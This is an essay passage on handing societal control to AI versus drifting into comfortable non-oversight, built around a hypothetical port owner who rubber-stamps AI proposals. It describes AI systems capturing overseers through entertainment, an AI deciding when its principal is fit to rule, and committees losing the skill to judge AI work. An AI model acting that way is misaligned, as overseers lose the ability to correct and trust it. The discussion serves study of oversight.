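Teslo, a scientist and writer who moved to San Francisco in late 2026, found many people there who welcomed handing control to AI or had resigned themselves to it. Someone building AI at a large company told her that he would prefer something other than rule by a hopefully benevolent AI, but could see no other outcome. She objects that people would become "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided. She asks what democracy would mean there, and when most of humanity would have consented to the handover.

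Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies supports some version of a handover. She bases this on her impression from conversations, not a survey, but the idea seems far more popular there than among the public. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) shares Teslo's dislike of a future in which "paternalistic intelligences" do everything essential.

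Teslo's objection would hold even if the AI never made a mistake. If people value governing themselves, a public that stops overseeing its AI loses something it values, even when the decisions improve. Voters already leave interest rates to central bankers and verdicts to judges, but they can elect a legislature that changes the rules. The objection is much weaker in the port owner's case. Her customers never governed the ports, so they lose no self-government when her system takes over from her. They care whether the cranes are safe and the lights stay on. An aligned AI could therefore make up for one owner's inattention more completely than for a whole public's.

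### Whether there is an alternative

In November 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies distanced themselves from the idea of handing control to AI. Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, let superintelligent AI make some decisions. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He wanted AI to stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car.

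Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's reply consistent with his other public statements. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is fair to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and points to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Both companies have commercial reasons to reject an idea most of the public dislikes, so their statements are weak evidence of what they would do with a superintelligent system.

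Amodei's distinction is also hard to apply to the port owner. Each of her forty proposals is a task, like driving a car, but together they amount to governing a country's ports and power stations. A society could hand over control in the same way, through many separate tasks, without ever voting on who should govern it.

Mowshowitz also opposes a handover, but he thinks every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligent AI, is either worse or too unstable to last. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed that people use aligned AIs to keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz calls Barak's post excellent of its type, but replies that the proposal needs a limit on the speed of progress and that Barak has no good way to set or enforce one.

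*What is it to solve the alignment problem* is more hopeful about keeping people in charge. It argues that developers can solve alignment without building an AI to which people would happily give arbitrary power. But people would still have to oversee the AI they did build, and stay attentive for as long as it exists rather than only until a handover. Capture is therefore a greater long-term danger to the opponents' plans than to Alexander's.

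### Handover compared with drift

The public or an owner could also lose control of AI gradually, by becoming too comfortable to oversee it, without anyone proposing that they give it up. This differs from a deliberate handover in four ways.

| | Deliberate handover | Drift through comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | People can debate the terms and vote on them | Nobody asks, because nobody proposes a transfer |
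| Checks beforehand | The AI gets authority only after passing tests | A good record takes the place of tests |
| Reversal | Depends on the terms | Easy in law, but harder as skills fade |
| Who notices a failure | Appointed monitors, and opponents of the transfer | Possibly nobody |

Drift is easier to reverse, at least at first, because the port owner keeps her legal authority and could start refusing proposals tomorrow. Alexander's sovereignty layer would be much harder to reverse, because an AI that gave up the missiles whenever a president asked could not stop that president from misusing them. Plan A does make some of its progress reversible, but that means destroying new data centres if the treaty collapses, not voters taking authority back from the AIs.

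*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AIs might return decisions to people, and so recommends keeping human institutions in place. A reader replied that this would not be enough, because people learn to judge difficult work by doing it. Those who only review an AI's proposals would gradually lose the ability to make the decisions themselves, though their reviews could sound competent long afterwards.

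The line between handover and drift may also be less clear than the table suggests. In *Types of handoff to AIs* (March 2026), Kokotajlo distinguishes *trust-handoff*, in which AIs could take over if they chose to, from *decision-handoff*, in which AIs effectively make the decisions, even if a person still approves them. He wants leaders to track when they are doing either. One reader doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that felt like "I'm handing off trust now".

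Kokotajlo's example of decision-handoff comes from the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*. An aligned AI called Safer-4, which obeys a human oversight committee, negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart by itself, and the committee raises no objection. Whenever members objected in the past, the AI patiently explained why they were wrong, and they came to agree. They stay quiet now because they have learned that objecting wastes time, not because anyone has entertained them.

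### Why supporters of a handover should object to capture

Alexander wants people to be satisfied that an AI is aligned before they put it in control. Their satisfaction is weak evidence of alignment if the AI has spent ten years making them content. Suppose half of all candidate systems are aligned, and an attentive committee approves 95 per cent of the aligned systems and 10 per cent of the misaligned ones. A system it approves then has about a 90 per cent chance of being aligned. If the committee has been won over by comfort and approves every system, that chance stays at 50 per cent.

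The committee would have to judge the AI's values and attitude to risk as well as its honesty. Kokotajlo compares an AI to a candidate for chief executive of a charity. The candidate may never lie to the board and may obey every order, yet still lead the charity in a direction the board would not have chosen, because their values or attitudes to risk differ. To spot this, the board must know what it wants. A port owner who has refused nothing for years may no longer know how much risk she would accept for cheaper electricity. If Wei Dai is right that even an aligned AI can corrupt human values, her answer might also reflect tastes she picked up from the serial.

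A supporter of handover can therefore still object to it happening through capture by AI-made pleasure. Capture might even delay a handover that would have been good for people. Kokotajlo's group expects leaders to trust AIs too early but to keep making decisions themselves for too long, when they mostly get in the way. A contented committee might keep that arrangement because nothing prompts it to reconsider.

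### What an aligned AI should do for an inattentive principal

The port owner's aligned system will notice that she approves proposals in three seconds each. It has at least four possible responses.

The system could obey her. This respects her authority, and it may be what she wants if she has understood what she is giving up and chosen to do so. But the system can learn very little about her wishes from three seconds of attention. If it treats each approval as a considered decision, it takes her signature to mean something she did not intend.

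The system could remind her with a weekly message saying that she had approved 280 proposals and opened none. This would take almost no effort and leave every choice to her. But she might soon dismiss the message as quickly as she approved the proposals, just as Claude Code's testers caught fewer dangerous commands the longer they worked. The reminder would probably work better if the system also sent it to a deputy or auditor she had appointed.

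The system could refuse to act without real review. For routine maintenance this would be a mistake, since ships would queue outside the harbour while the work waited for her approval. For a decision that nobody could undo, such as selling a power station, waiting is usually safer. The system could ask her to explain the main risk in her own words before it went ahead. It could also separate questions of fact, where it knows more than she does, from questions about what she wants. For example, she can answer "Would you accept two more blackouts a year for bills that are 5 per cent lower?" without studying forty forecasts.

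Finally, it could limit the entertainment by ending each episode after an hour or withholding the next one until she has read three proposals. This deals with capture most directly, but is also the easiest to call *paternalism*, or restricting people for their own good.

The charge of paternalism has force when only the owner would suffer. An adult may waste her evenings, and a system that rations her pleasures treats her as a child. But millions of people depend on her ports and power stations. Airlines forbid pilots to drink before a flight to protect passengers, rather than to improve the pilots' characters. For the same reason, the system may decline to carry out a dangerous order that she hasn't read, but it may not interrupt her show when her work is done.

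Rationing is also dangerous because a system that decides when its principal is fit to rule has taken over part of her power. The ministers Ibn Khaldun described also claimed to be protecting young rulers who were not ready to govern. A misaligned system could use the same excuse, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish it from a system that was really protecting its principal.

She could avoid much of this by setting the limits herself while she still reads the proposals. She might instruct the system to pause the serial whenever she misses a planted error, and give a deputy the sole power to lift the pause. If she later demanded the serial back, the system would be enforcing her own earlier decision rather than acting on its opinion of her. But people are entitled to change their minds, so it is hard to say why her earlier wishes should always override her later ones. A fair compromise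 would be to let her cancel the rule, with the deputy present, after a week without the serial.

### What would be left for people to do

Even a person who wanted to keep overseeing a powerful AI might ask what purpose her oversight served. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which technology can do everything better than people can. He distinguishes losing one's job to machines, which leaves plenty of leisure pursuits, from a deeper redundancy in which those pursuits also lose their practical point. People have less reason to exercise if a drug keeps them fit, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge into their heads.

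Bostrom thinks some purposes could survive. People can set themselves goals that only their own effort will meet, as they do in games. They can also do things that matter to someone because of who does them, such as keeping a promise or carrying on a family tradition. Self-government might be a purpose of this kind. Citizens who care about deciding for themselves would have a reason to follow public affairs even when an AI would choose better.

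A council that debated for enjoyment wouldn't necessarily oversee AI well. It could keep debating while the AI made every decision that mattered, and its members might find this more satisfying than checking forecasts. The debates would help with oversight only if the council sometimes had real authority and had to live with the results of its decisions.

But people keep up difficult skills for pleasure. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, and people still study openings and compete for titles. A country that wanted to be able to take back control of its ports from AI could let volunteers run one small harbour without it for a month each year, and publish how much worse they did than the AI.
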